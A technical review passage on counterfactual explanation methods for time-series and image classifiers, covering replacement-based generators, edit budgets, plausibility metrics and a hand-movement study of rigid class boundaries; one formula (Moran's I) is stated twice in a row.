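In one example, the classifier correctly recognised a program that kept claiming memory without releasing it. Replacing two channels, both counts of memory allocations, with those from a healthy run changed the label to "healthy". Most of the method's explanations used fewer than three channels, though hard cases needed up to ten. *UniCoMTE* (2025) has since applied the same kind of replacement to heart recordings.

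For images, Goyal and colleagues lay a grid over the network's features and copy cells from a second image. If $F$ holds the features of the first image and $F'$ those of the second, the edited features are

$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F + a \circ P F' .$$

The vector $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace, and $\circ$ multiplies each cell's features by the matching entry of the vector. The matrix $P$ rearranges the second image's cells, so a cell can move to a different place. Each bird photograph has a 7 by 7 grid of cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairings. A greedy search tries them all, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the label changes.

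Handwritten digits needed 2.67 swaps on average. Birds needed an average of 5.3 when the target was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one, so more distant classes took more swaps. A budget of six swaps would exceed the average for similar species but fall short of the average for random ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Native Guide and the greedy version of CoMTE can both continue until they have copied everything. Ates and colleagues state the resulting guarantee that, if the classifier assigns the distractor to the target class, some set of at most $m$ swaps succeeds. Several ordinary design choices can invalidate this guarantee.

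The classifier itself must assign the neighbour to the target class, because its prediction may differ from the recorded label. If the classifier mistakes a clothes-peg recording for "touching fingertips", a full copy of that recording will get the same wrong label. The neighbour must also reach any probability threshold the search sets. A distractor with a target-class probability of 0.8 is a valid counterfactual, but a search with a threshold of 0.95 could copy all of it and still fail. Ates and colleagues therefore require the distractor to reach the threshold, and CONFETTI halts at the start if no neighbour does.

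Sometimes there is no neighbour because the classifier assigns none of the available examples to the target class. The tscf-eval code then uses the average of all its reference examples and warns that the result may not be valid. Schlegel and Seidl also note that methods based on real examples may do worse when a dataset has few examples of the target class.

A search can also stop before it reaches the full copy. When Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran CoMTE with one distractor and at most 100 iterations, only 93% of its edits were valid for one type of network and 91% for another. This is probably because CoMTE turns to the greedy search only when hill climbing finds no useful swap, so it can stop with a set of swaps that raises the target probability without changing the label.

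SETS can run out of shapelets before the label changes, or find none that occur in only one class, and it has no full copy to use instead. In the same tests, it returned an edit for about 94% of inputs, and only about 77% of those edits were valid.

Mixing several neighbours also removes the guarantee. If the thumb comes from one peg recording and the index finger from another, even a complete replacement is a new combination, and the classifier may assign it to any class. For this reason, Ates and colleagues take all the channels of an edit from one distractor. Their method, CoMTE, tries several distractors separately and keeps the best result.

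The pieces also need to keep the positions they had in their original image. Goyal and colleagues' greedy search can place cells anywhere, so after 49 swaps it could have put all of the second bird's parts in the wrong places. In practice, the label changed after far fewer swaps.

IMFACT never arrives at a real example, even when it replaces everything it can. Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues (2026), in *IMFACT*, designed it for vibrations and other oscillating signals, where the classes differ in frequency rather than in any particular stretch of time. It splits a recording into oscillations $c_1, \dots, c_K$, from fastest to slowest, and a remaining trend $r$:

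$$x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k + r .$$

IMFACT splits the neighbour $n$ in the same way, with trend $r_n$, and replaces the input's oscillations with the neighbour's one at a time until the label changes. It always keeps the input's own trend. If it replaces every oscillation, the result is therefore

$$x' = n - r_n + r .$$

Suppose the input's trend stays at 30 and the neighbour's at 50. The final edit is then the neighbour shifted down by 20, so a classifier that relies on the overall level may keep the original label. Schlegel and colleagues count such a case as a failure.

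With the recommended settings, no such failures occurred in 50 recordings of a motor's vibrations and 50 of fruit flies' wingbeats. This fits the choice of data, because these classes differ mainly in their oscillations. It gives little evidence about whether the edits would work for movements that differ in how far a finger bends.

### A budget of two swaps

An edit budget can prevent a counterfactual from crossing the decision boundary even when the neighbour is good. Suppose a classifier divides each recording into four windows, scores each one and adds up the scores, assigning the target class if the total is above 0. The generator may replace at most two windows.

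In the first pair of recordings, the input's windows score −4, −3, −3 and −2, and the neighbour's score 3, 2, 2 and 1. Replacing the first window raises the total by 7, and the others add 5, 5 and 3. In the second pair, the input scores −1 in every window and the neighbour scores 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the swaps add 3, 2, 2 and 2. If the generator makes the most useful swaps first, the totals are:

| Windows replaced | Rigid pair | Porous pair |
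|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −4 |
| 1 | −5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |

With two swaps, the first edit reaches the boundary but does not cross it, while the second succeeds. Both would succeed with a budget of three. The neighbour does not cause the failure, since the rigid pair's neighbour has the higher score (8 against 5).

In general, if the input's windows score $s_i$ and the neighbour's score $n_i$, the best total after $B$ swaps is

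$$\sum_i s_i + \text{the sum of the } B \text{ largest values of } (n_i - s_i) .$$

Multiplying every score by ten would make the classifier far more confident but would not change the number of swaps needed, which depends on how the evidence is spread over the windows. Suppose the input's windows score −9, −1, −1 and −1, and the neighbour's score 5, 1, 1 and 1. The totals are still −12 and 8, as in the rigid pair, but swapping only the first window now brings the input's total to 2. Two classes can therefore be equally easy to tell apart but differ in how much of a recording the generator has to replace.

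Schlegel and colleagues ran Native Guide on the same motor and fruit fly recordings. Every edit was valid, but the edits changed an average of 59% of the time steps in the motor recordings and 55% in the fruit fly recordings. At least nine of the 50 motor edits must have changed more than half of the recording, because if only eight had, the average could not have exceeded 58%. If edits had been limited to half of the recording, the same search would therefore have failed at least nine times.

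One variant of CONFETTI has roughly this kind of budget. Without importance weights, it skips the stage that can copy the whole neighbour and searches only stretches of up to half the series. Paredes Cetina and colleagues found that the full method returned an edit for every input with both types of network, while this variant did so for 99.4% of inputs with one type and 100% with the other. The difference was not statistically significant. So half the series was nearly always enough on these datasets, and whether a given budget causes failures depends heavily on the data.

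### Mixtures that score differently from their parts

Real classifiers do not simply add up the contributions of separate windows. A neural network's score can also depend on how parts of a recording relate to each other, so a mixture can score higher or lower than that sum.

Suppose the classifier for the porous pair now subtracts 3 points wherever a copied window meets an original one. The best totals after one, two and three swaps become −4, −2 and 0. Only the fourth swap, which removes the last join, brings the total above 0, to 5, so the pair is now rigid even though neither recording has changed.

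The joins can also have the opposite effect. If each one added 3 points, the rigid pair would cross the boundary after two swaps, with a total of 3. The edit would be valid only because of a feature that occurs in neither recording. A replacement-based edit can therefore depend on the same kind of off-manifold sensitivity as a gradient-based one, even though every value in it is real.

Greedy searches can also miss replacements that work only in combination. Suppose a classifier recognises a peg movement only when the thumb and index finger close together. Replacing either finger alone changes nothing, so nothing guides the first step of the search to the right channel, and the search may reach its limit after trying others. An exhaustive search over pairs would find the answer, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 839 channels forming about 350,000 pairs and 98 million triples.

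Methods that copy a single stretch have similar trouble with gradual patterns. Schlegel and Seidl point out that these methods may find no valid edit when the boundary between classes depends on subtle global trends. If two classes differ by a slow drift across the whole recording, each short stretch contains only a small part of the difference.

### Why real pieces can make an unrealistic whole

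Copied values are real, but the edited recording as a whole may be one that could never occur. The most visible problem is a jump at a seam, where a copied stretch begins or ends. The tscf-eval version of Native Guide pastes in the neighbour's values without smoothing. If a finger joint is at 20 degrees in the fingertip recording and 55 degrees in the peg recording at the seam, it has to move 35 degrees in a hundredth of a second, which is 3,500 degrees per second.

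CONFETTI can create many more seams, because it chooses between the two recordings value by value. A joint could alternate between 20 and 55 degrees from one reading to the next. Taking values from a real neighbour only makes each value realistic on its own, though Paredes Cetina and colleagues describe CONFETTI as plausible by design for this reason.

Replacement can also fail when the same movement occurs at different times in the input and the neighbour. Suppose the hand closes between readings 40 and 70 in the input and between readings 80 and 110 in the neighbour. Copying readings 75 to 115 from the neighbour makes the hand close twice, while copying readings 40 to 70 removes the only closing movement. People perform a movement at different speeds, so the same position in two recordings can correspond to different parts of it. The coffee spectra do not have this problem because each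 position always stands for the same wavelength.

The equivalent in images is a part in the wrong place. In one of Goyal and colleagues' less successful examples, the long legs of one bird replaced the head of another. In another, the method correctly picked out the colour of the neck, but the birds' poses did not match. The researchers found that the copied and replaced regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. The composite pictures in their paper are only illustrations, since the classifier receives the swapped features, not the pictures.

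SETS rescales the segments it inserts to the feature's original range, which can distort the pattern. If an input's joint moves only between 10 and 30 degrees, fitting a bend of 20 to 80 degrees into that range would keep its shape but shrink it to a third of its size. The movement might then be too small to count as opening a peg.

CoMTE avoids seams in time because it copies whole channels, but the copied channels may not fit the ones it leaves unchanged. Ates and colleagues argue that their replacements are feasible and realistic, since each series comes from the same computer system. They also criticise other explanation methods for testing impossible combinations, such as a 75th percentile below the 50th percentile of the same channel. CoMTE rules out such combinations within a channel but not between channels. In the memory example, the edited sample takes its allocation counts from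 a healthy run and everything else from the faulty one, so it could show memory running out although nothing is allocating it. Similarly, in an edited hand movement, the thumb could close as if to pinch a peg while the opposing finger stretches away.

IMFACT also creates no seams in time, but the oscillations it exchanges may not match. The second oscillation in one recording can reflect a different physical process from the second in another, so exchanging them could remove one vibration and duplicate another. In the motor recordings, about 6% of the edited values lay outside the target class's range in the training data.

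It is hard to say how often patchworks are unrealistic in practice, because the answer depends strongly on the outlier test used. Delaney and colleagues ran four such tests on five datasets to compare Native Guide with the method of Wachter and colleagues, which they ran with a gradient-free optimiser. The tests flagged a smaller share of Native Guide's edits in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but one test still flagged half of its edits on one dataset. When Bahri and colleagues evaluated CoMTE on the solar data, one test flagged 82% of its edits, while two others flagged less than 1%. Copying real pieces thus seems to help, but it does not ensure a plausible result.

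### What smoothing and context matching repair

Smoothing deals with the jumps. Instead of switching from one recording to the other at once, the generator fades between them over several readings:

$$x'(t) = (1 - w(t))\,x(t) + w(t)\,n(t) ,$$

where $w(t)$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. Spread over ten readings, the jump of 35 degrees becomes a change of 3.5 degrees per reading, or 350 degrees per second. The blended readings are averages of two movements, however, and may show a posture that belongs to neither. Smoothing also leaves a second closing of the hand in place and does nothing about channels that do not belong together.

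Fading at the edges can also make an edit invalid. If it reduces the effect of each swap to 80%, two swaps in the porous pair add 4 points instead of 5. The total then reaches only 0, so an edit that would have succeeded without fading fails.

Context matching addresses the timing by comparing what comes before and after each candidate piece with what surrounds the gap in the input. The generator then copies the piece whose surroundings fit best, so a closing movement would replace another closing movement even if they happened at different times. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) do something similar for images by requiring the old and new regions to show the same part of the object. Their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently than those of a competing method. The method also draws on several images of the target class, which reduced the number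 of replacements but gives up the guarantee that comes with a single neighbour.

A piece that fits its surroundings well may also resemble the original, and so carry less evidence for the target class. Suppose the best-fitting pieces for the rigid pair score 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Two swaps then bring the total only to −3, whereas the less suitable pieces brought it to 0. Combining the two repairs, smoothing and context matching, does not guarantee a realistic movement either. Zaidi and colleagues show an edit from a generator that used both, which left the label unchanged and still made the finger joints oscillate in a physically implausible way.

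## How distance from the data manifold is measured

The exact location of the data manifold is unknown except in artificial datasets such as MNIST32. Researchers have a finite set of examples and have to guess the manifold's shape between them. Any claim that an edit is off the manifold therefore depends on a proxy, a number computed from the edited input and the available data. Two proxies can give opposite results for the same edit.

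### Three questions that one score can mix up

"Plausible" can mean that an edited window looks like a real recording, regardless of the movement. It can also mean that the window looks like the target class, or that a hand could get from the original movement to the edited one through realistic intermediate steps.

A counterfactual can look real without resembling the target class, and it can do both without being connected to the original by closely spaced real examples. An unedited fingertip recording looks real but does not look like somebody opening a peg. A real peg recording meets both conditions, but there may be no recordings of anything in between. Suppose the real examples in the two-feature example sit on the line at $x_1$ = −2.4, −2, −1.6, 1.6, 2 and 2.4. An edit from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) ends exactly on a real example of the other class, but any chain of real examples between the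 two points includes a jump of 3.2, eight times the spacing elsewhere. The measures below do not detect this gap because they use only the end point. This omission is serious for a loan applicant, who has to go through the intermediate steps, but less serious for an explanation that only compares two movements.

An overview by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, sorts the usual measures into outlier tests and distances to training data. Researchers can apply either kind to the whole dataset or to the target class alone, so measures with the same name can test different things.

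### Mahalanobis distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of a class, in units of the class's own spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the class mean and $\Sigma$ is the class covariance matrix, which contains each feature's variance and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation and then taking the Euclidean distance.

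In the two-feature example, let the target class have its mean at (2, 0), and give the line a little thickness, with standard deviations of 2 along $x_1$ and 0.1 along $x_2$. The smallest gradient edit ended at (−1.8, 0.6), so

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{-3.8}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^2} = \sqrt{3.61 + 36} \approx 6.3 .$$

The edit along the line ended at (0, 0), which has a distance of 1. If the target class follows a bell curve in both directions, about 61% of its members are further out than (0, 0), but only about one in 400 million is further out than the gradient edit. The gradient edit reached the decision boundary but ended three times as far from the target class as the original input at (−2, 0), which had a distance of 2.

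Nearly all of the 6.3 comes from the assumed thickness of 0.1. A thickness of 0.2 would give 3.6, and 0.05 would give 12.1. With zero thickness, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance is undefined. This can happen with hand recordings. At 3,000 readings per window, the covariance matrix has about 4.5 million distinct entries, and the usual estimate has no inverse unless there are more than 3,000 windows. Researchers can add a small constant to every variance or measure the distance in a space with fewer dimensions, but either choice affects the scale of the result.

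Zaidi and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three typical target-class windows. They do not say how they estimated the covariance, or whether they measured distance in joint angles or in the classifier's internal representation. Readers can still use the distances to rank edits, but a single value is hard to interpret. Its interpretation also depends on the number of dimensions. A distance of 6.3 is extreme with two features, but a typical member of a class with 3,000 uncorrelated features is about 55 from the class mean.

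The formula also assumes that a class forms a single oval cloud. If some people open a peg with the index finger and others with the little finger, the average of the two movements would have a distance of zero, although nobody moves like that. Density models can handle other shapes. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) scores plausibility by log-likelihood under a neural network that estimates how densely real data fill each region. (For a single bell-shaped cloud, the log-likelihood is a constant minus $D^2/2$, so it ranks points as the Mahalanobis distance does.) But such a network needs more data, and it still has to extrapolate the density in empty regions, where many counterfactuals end up.

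### Distance to real examples

Measuring a counterfactual's distance to the nearest real examples requires no assumption about the shape of a class. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) defines closeness as the average Manhattan distance to the five nearest training examples.

In long recordings, small differences add up to a large Euclidean distance. A copy of a real peg recording that is one degree off in all 3,000 readings is at a distance of 55 from the original, farther than a copy with one impossible jump of 40 degrees. The same movement performed a fifth of a second later can also be far from the original recording.

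Dynamic time warping deals with timing by stretching or compressing two series until they match as well as possible:

$$\text{DTW}(X, Y) = \min_{A} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(x_i - y_j)^2 .$$

The matrix $A$ contains a 1 wherever the alignment pairs reading $i$ of one series with reading $j$ of the other. The alignment must run from the first pair to the last without going backwards. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 have a Euclidean distance of 1.4 but a time-warping distance of zero. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) averages the time-warping distance over the ten nearest examples of the target class.

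Stretching a sequence in time adds nothing to the distance, so the distance does not reflect speed. A joint that goes 0, 20, 40 has a distance of zero from one that goes 0, 0, 20, 20, 40, 40, so a movement too fast for any hand could still score well. Averaging over neighbours also works best when they share a pattern. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that, in a varied class, the nearest examples may not represent the class coherently.

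Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, measure distance in the classifier's last layer instead. They argue that distances between raw series can misrepresent the distribution and that many datasets are too small for training an autoencoder easily. If $r$ is the edited input's representation in that layer and $d_5(r)$ its average squared distance to the five nearest training representations, their score is

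$$\frac{d_5(r)}{\text{average of } d_5(r_i) \text{ over the training examples}} ,$$

so a value of 1 means that the edit is about as close to its neighbours as a training example usually is. They computed it once for the whole training set and once for the target class, and the two versions ranked the methods similarly.

This measure depends on the classifier, because the last layer keeps mainly the information the classifier uses. In the two-feature example, the gradient edit and the edit along the line both end at a score of 0. If the representation were the score alone, the measure could not distinguish them. Real networks keep more than one number, and the measure did detect some implausible edits. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand positions from actors drawing a gun or pointing a finger, Wachter's method put a zigzag into one recording, which moved it far from the training data in the last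 layer. But the method ranked just behind Native Guide for plausibility on one type of network and lower on two others. Some of that change may reflect real differences in plausibility, since a different classifier also leads to different edits.

### Outlier tests

The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. *ACE* (2025) gives it as

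$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{average lrd of the } k \text{ examples nearest to } x}{\text{lrd of } x} ,$$

where lrd, the local reachability density, is roughly 1 divided by a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours. According to *ElliCE* (2026), a value near 1 means that the point lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a higher value means that its region is sparser. *ACE* uses the factor as a hard limit and typically discards any candidate above 1.5.

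Because the test is relative, it gets more lenient as data get scarcer. If real examples are about 0.1 apart, a point 0.6 away from them has a factor of roughly 6 and fails. If they are 0.5 apart, the same point scores about 1.2 and passes.

An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data, one feature at a time, and counts how many it takes to separate a point from the rest. Outliers need fewer cuts. Common settings are 100 trees, each with at most eight cuts per point. The forest therefore checks at most 800 of the 3,000 readings in a hand window, so it would miss an impossible jump in a few of the others.

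### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct real data, so it should reconstruct other data poorly. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) therefore scores plausibility by the squared difference between a counterfactual and its reconstruction.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that reconstruction error can fail badly as a measure of distance from the data. A linear autoencoder projects each point onto a flat subspace, so it perfectly reproduces any point already in that subspace, however far that point is from the data. In the two-feature example, an autoencoder that had learned the line would give the gradient edit, which steps off the line, a squared error of 0.36. It would give (1000, 0), which is on the line but far past the end of the data, an error of zero.

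They found the same problem in networks with ReLUs. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and then looked for images that it reconstructed well. One image resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed real digit had an error of 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while every real digit had an error of at least 1.61. The mixture is more worrying for counterfactuals, because an edit that stops just past the boundary may well be a mixture of two classes.

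The failures occurred in only some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared from one round of training to the next. An autoencoder that seems to work may therefore still fail in this way on some inputs.

### Moran's I

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, suggest a much simpler check for images. Moran's I, a statistic from geography, measures how similar neighbouring pixels are:

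$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} .$$

Moran's $I$ measures how strongly the brightness of neighboring pixels is correlated, and is defined as $I = \frac{n}{W} \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$. Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean brightness. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $j$ is one of the eight around pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. Values of $I$ near 1 indicate smooth patches, values near 0 indicate random noise, and values near −1 indicate alternating light and dark pixels.

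In one example, a handwritten 7 scored 0.723. Three methods altered it to look more like a 3 and produced images that scored between 0.685 and 0.728. A fourth left a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and its image scored only 0.451.

Moran's I needs no training data or generative model, but it therefore contains no information about what real digits look like. A smooth blob would score well, and so would an image that has hardly changed. Kareem and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the original's Moran's I. On digits, the smallest average change (0.06) came from a version of Wachter's method, probably because it made by far the smallest edits. They propose using the statistic as a filter for structural faults, alongside other measures.

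### Failed edits that score well

An edit that barely changes a real recording will usually look real, whether or not it gets near the target class. For example, Kostrzewa and colleagues ran Glacier, which optimises the series under constraints that keep it close to the original, on GunPoint. None of its edits changed the classifier's label, so its validity was 0.000. Its isolation-forest score, the share of edits that the forest accepted as normal, was 1.000.

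In Glacier's result on GunPoint, the score on this test shows only that the edited series still resembled real recordings of some kind. The classifier was 100% accurate on GunPoint and assigned none of these edits to the other class, which makes it hard to accept Kostrzewa and colleagues' interpretation of high scores as a sign that edits fit the target class.

The test also failed to separate good edits from poor ones on Epilepsy, a set of multichannel recordings. M-CELS and the paper's own method both scored 1.000. But only about 27% of M-CELS's edits changed the label, and their average time-warping distance from the target class was 19.2, compared with 3.4 for the paper's method.

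Measuring distance to the target class reduces the problem but does not remove it. On GunPoint, Glacier's failed edits were on average closer to the target class (0.44) than M-CELS's edits (2.32), although 42.5% of M-CELS's edits were valid. GunPoint's two movements are so similar that Glacier scored better by changing almost nothing than M-CELS did by partly succeeding. Reporting the unedited input's distance to the target class would expose such cases. In the two-feature example, that distance is 2 and the gradient edit's is 6.3, so the edit moved the input away from the target class.

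### Averages over successes and measures that a method optimised

Leaving failed edits out of the average distance creates the opposite distortion. Suppose one method reaches the target class for two easy inputs out of ten, at a distance of 3 each. Another reaches it for the same two inputs at the same distance, and for the other eight at a distance of 8. Their averages are 3 and 7, so the second method looks less plausible even though it did at least as well on every input.

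Zaidi and colleagues average their Mahalanobis distances over successful edits only, and Kareem and colleagues do the same with their plausibility scores. In Kareem and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the PIECE method had the best or joint best score on three of five plausibility measures but reached the target class only 27% of the time, so its successes may have been the easier cases. A fairer comparison of two methods would use only the inputs for which both succeeded and report validity next to the distances.

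A method also has an advantage on any measure it was built to optimise. Kostrzewa and colleagues include a smoothed time-warping distance in their method's objective, and they say its good results on that distance are to be expected. Alibi-Proto-CF may have had the same kind of advantage in Kareem and colleagues' comparison. Its objective included an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and it did best on a score based on autoencoders but worst on both Moran's I and similarity to real images of the target class.

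Rewarding a generator for a plausibility metric does not guarantee the best score on that metric. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) rewards its generator for a good local outlier factor and evaluates it on the same measure, but a version of the older method DiCE that looks up nearby training examples scored better on all five datasets in the comparison. CounterFlowNet's reward also favours small and sparse edits, which can conflict with plausibility.

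### Agreement between measures, and with people

The measures rank edits differently, which suggests that they don't capture one underlying property. Kareem and colleagues compared the autoencoder score, where lower is better, with similarity to real target-class images, where higher is better, on 22,877 edited digits and 12,353 edited photographs. Agreement would have produced a strong negative correlation, but the correlations were 0.014 for digits and −0.066 for photographs. Moran's I and similarity agreed slightly better, with correlations of 0.262 and 0.17.

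When these measures disagree, a study's conclusion can depend on which one it reports, as with the outlier tests on CoMTE's edits to the solar data. The measures can still be useful, since they partly assess different properties.

Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for plausibility and four other qualities. Across all counterfactuals, closeness to the training data had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between -0.1 and 0.1). Of the seven measures tested, only the trust score had a significant correlation (0.307), which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The trust score divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, so it depends on which class a counterfactual resembles more, not just on whether it resembles real data.

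All 85 counterfactuals came from one generator, which steers its edits towards typical members of the target class. Few of them may have been implausible, which would weaken any correlation between the measures and people's ratings. The raters also agreed little with one another, so some of the mismatch may come from the ratings rather than the measures.

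## Rigid decision boundaries: the hand-movement experiment

Zaidi and colleagues measured the success of counterfactual generators separately for every pair of six hand movements, which shows whether a method fails everywhere or only between certain classes. Comparisons usually report only one success rate per dataset. The two gradient-based generators changed the label in 84% and 83% of attempts, and the two replacement-based generators in 19% and 30%. At four of the 15 boundaries between movements, the replacement-based edits almost always failed, although the classifiers separated those movements with at least 98.5% accuracy.

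### Six movements and fifteen boundaries

The recordings come from 17 adults aged 22 to 37 and 17 aged 62 to 80. In each task, as Reichert and colleagues describe it, the thumb works with each of the other fingers in turn. Zaidi and colleagues number the tasks as follows:

- T1: moving clothes pegs.
- T2: touching the fingertips.
- T3 and T4: turning a 5.7 cm Rubik's cube clockwise (T3) or counter-clockwise (T4) with the hand above it, as if closing or opening a jar.
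- T5 and T6: turning a 2.1 cm cube clockwise (T5) or counter-clockwise (T6) with the hand beside it, as if closing or opening a bottle.

A click paced the fingertip task, so each touch and stretch took two seconds. A 1.5-second window therefore never contains a full cycle, and two fingertip windows can show quite different parts of the movement.

At every reading, the classifiers receive each joint's angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration. They represent the hand as a network in which the four joints of each finger form a chain and the base joints connect across the palm. A classifier combines each joint's values with those of its neighbours at each reading, and a recurrent network then processes the sequence forwards and backwards. Zaidi and colleagues trained the 15 pairwise classifiers in each of five folds (different splits into training and test data), or 75 in all. Within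 each fold, no person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy averaged 96.9%, and ranged from 90.4% for T1–T5 to 98.9% for T1–T4 and T2–T4.

The generators edit only the angles, and the program then recalculates the velocities and accelerations, which the classifier also uses. This keeps the three consistent, but small, rapid edits to the angles can cause very large changes in the other two. If an angle alternates by one degree from one reading to the next, the velocity swings between 100 and −100 degrees per second, and the acceleration reaches 20,000 degrees per second squared.

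Every edit starts from a prototype, one of the three windows closest to the average of its class in the classifier's internal representation. Zaidi and colleagues say they chose prototypes from the training windows but also that every edit started from a held-out window, and they do not reconcile the two statements. Windows nearer the decision boundary would presumably be easier to move across it, so results from these typical windows describe the middle of each class better than its edges.

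### The four generators

- NEPO (Normal-Embedding Prior Optimization) finds the parts of the recording that most influence the classifier and optimises the angles there. Its objective rewards a higher score for the target class and penalises edits that are large, spread out or jerky.
- Residual splits the recording into a shared component, which it has learned, and a remainder that carries the evidence for a particular class. It then shrinks the remainder step by step.
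- GACP (Graph-Aware Contextual Patching) replaces selected parts of the recording with similar-looking pieces from the target class and smooths the joins.
- GACP-Context does the same but chooses pieces whose surroundings match those of the part it replaces.

Zaidi and colleagues group Residual with NEPO as gradient-based, but it is not a plain gradient search. In its simplest form, such a method would compute

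$$x' = s + \alpha r ,$$

where $s$ is the shared component, $r$ the remainder and $\alpha$ a number that falls from 1 towards 0. Nothing in this formula refers to the target class. The edit can still succeed because each classifier has only two labels to give. A fingertip window that loses whatever made it look like fingertips may get the label "clothes peg" without gaining any feature of a peg movement.

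The replacement-based generators also need a rule for choosing which real windows to copy from. Zaidi and colleagues tried nine: the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10 windows of the target class, those at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of distance, the five furthest, and five at random. NEPO and Residual ran once for each combination of a source prototype and a target prototype. With nine such combinations per fold, the number of attempts for each pair of movements is

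$$5 \times 9 \times (2 \times 9 + 2 \times 1) = 900 ,$$

which makes 13,500 attempts for all 15 pairs.

### The transition graph

The counterfactual transition graph has one node per movement and one edge per pair. The weight of an edge, $w$, is the mean validity of the 900 attempts, and rigidity is one minus this weight:

$$\text{rigidity}(A, B) = 1 - w(A, B) .$$

A boundary with $w = 0.08$ has a rigidity of 0.92, so 92% of the attempts to cross it failed. The table gives the four most rigid pairs, four that are more porous, and the average over all 15 pairs. The last column is the mean Mahalanobis distance from the successful edits to the nearest target prototype.

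| Pair | Accuracy | Mean validity $w$ | GACP | GACP-Context | NEPO | Residual | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1–T2 (peg, fingertips) | 0.985 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 10.9 |
| T1–T3 (peg, large cube clockwise) | 0.988 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 15.9 |
| T1–T4 (peg, large cube counter-clockwise) | 0.989 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 23.5 |
| T2–T3 (fingertips, large cube clockwise) | 0.987 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
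| T5–T6 (small cube, both directions) | 0.941 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.4 |
| T1–T5 (peg, small cube clockwise) | 0.904 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| T2–T4 (fingertips, large cube counter-clockwise) | 0.989 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| T2–T5 (fingertips, small cube clockwise) | 0.980 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.969 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 7.6 |

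Zaidi and colleagues also grouped the movements by rigidity. The clothes peg (T1) split off first. The next split separated T3 and T6 from T2, T4 and T5, so the groups follow neither cube size nor turn direction. But the peg is less isolated than this grouping suggests, since T1–T5 has the fourth-highest mean validity of the 15 pairs.

### Accuracy and rigidity

As one might expect, edits tended to cross a boundary more easily when the classifier often confused the two classes, but the evidence is weak. Across the 15 pairs, accuracy and mean validity have a rank correlation of −0.37. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). The pairs are also not independent, because each movement appears in five of them. Zaidi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not significant but still call the trend clear.

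Much of the correlation comes from the clothes peg (T1). Without the five pairs that include T1, the correlation over the remaining ten is only about −0.12. Pairs with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in rigidity. T1–T4 and T2–T4 both have an accuracy of 0.989, but their mean validities are 0.11 and 0.49.

If the negative sign is real, one possible reason is that large differences between some movements raise accuracy and make replacement less successful, though the experiment did not test this. When two movements differ in nearly every joint throughout the window, a classifier can easily separate them, but a generator allowed to replace only part of the window leaves plenty of evidence for the original movement.

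Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. They kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its final linear classifier, so the data stayed in place while the boundary moved. They then used a gradient search to try to change each input's predicted label while keeping the network's internal representation of the input within a set distance of the original. The further the boundary lay from the data on average, the fewer searches succeeded, though accuracy hardly changed. They could predict success better by also considering the distance to the nearest examples of the target class.

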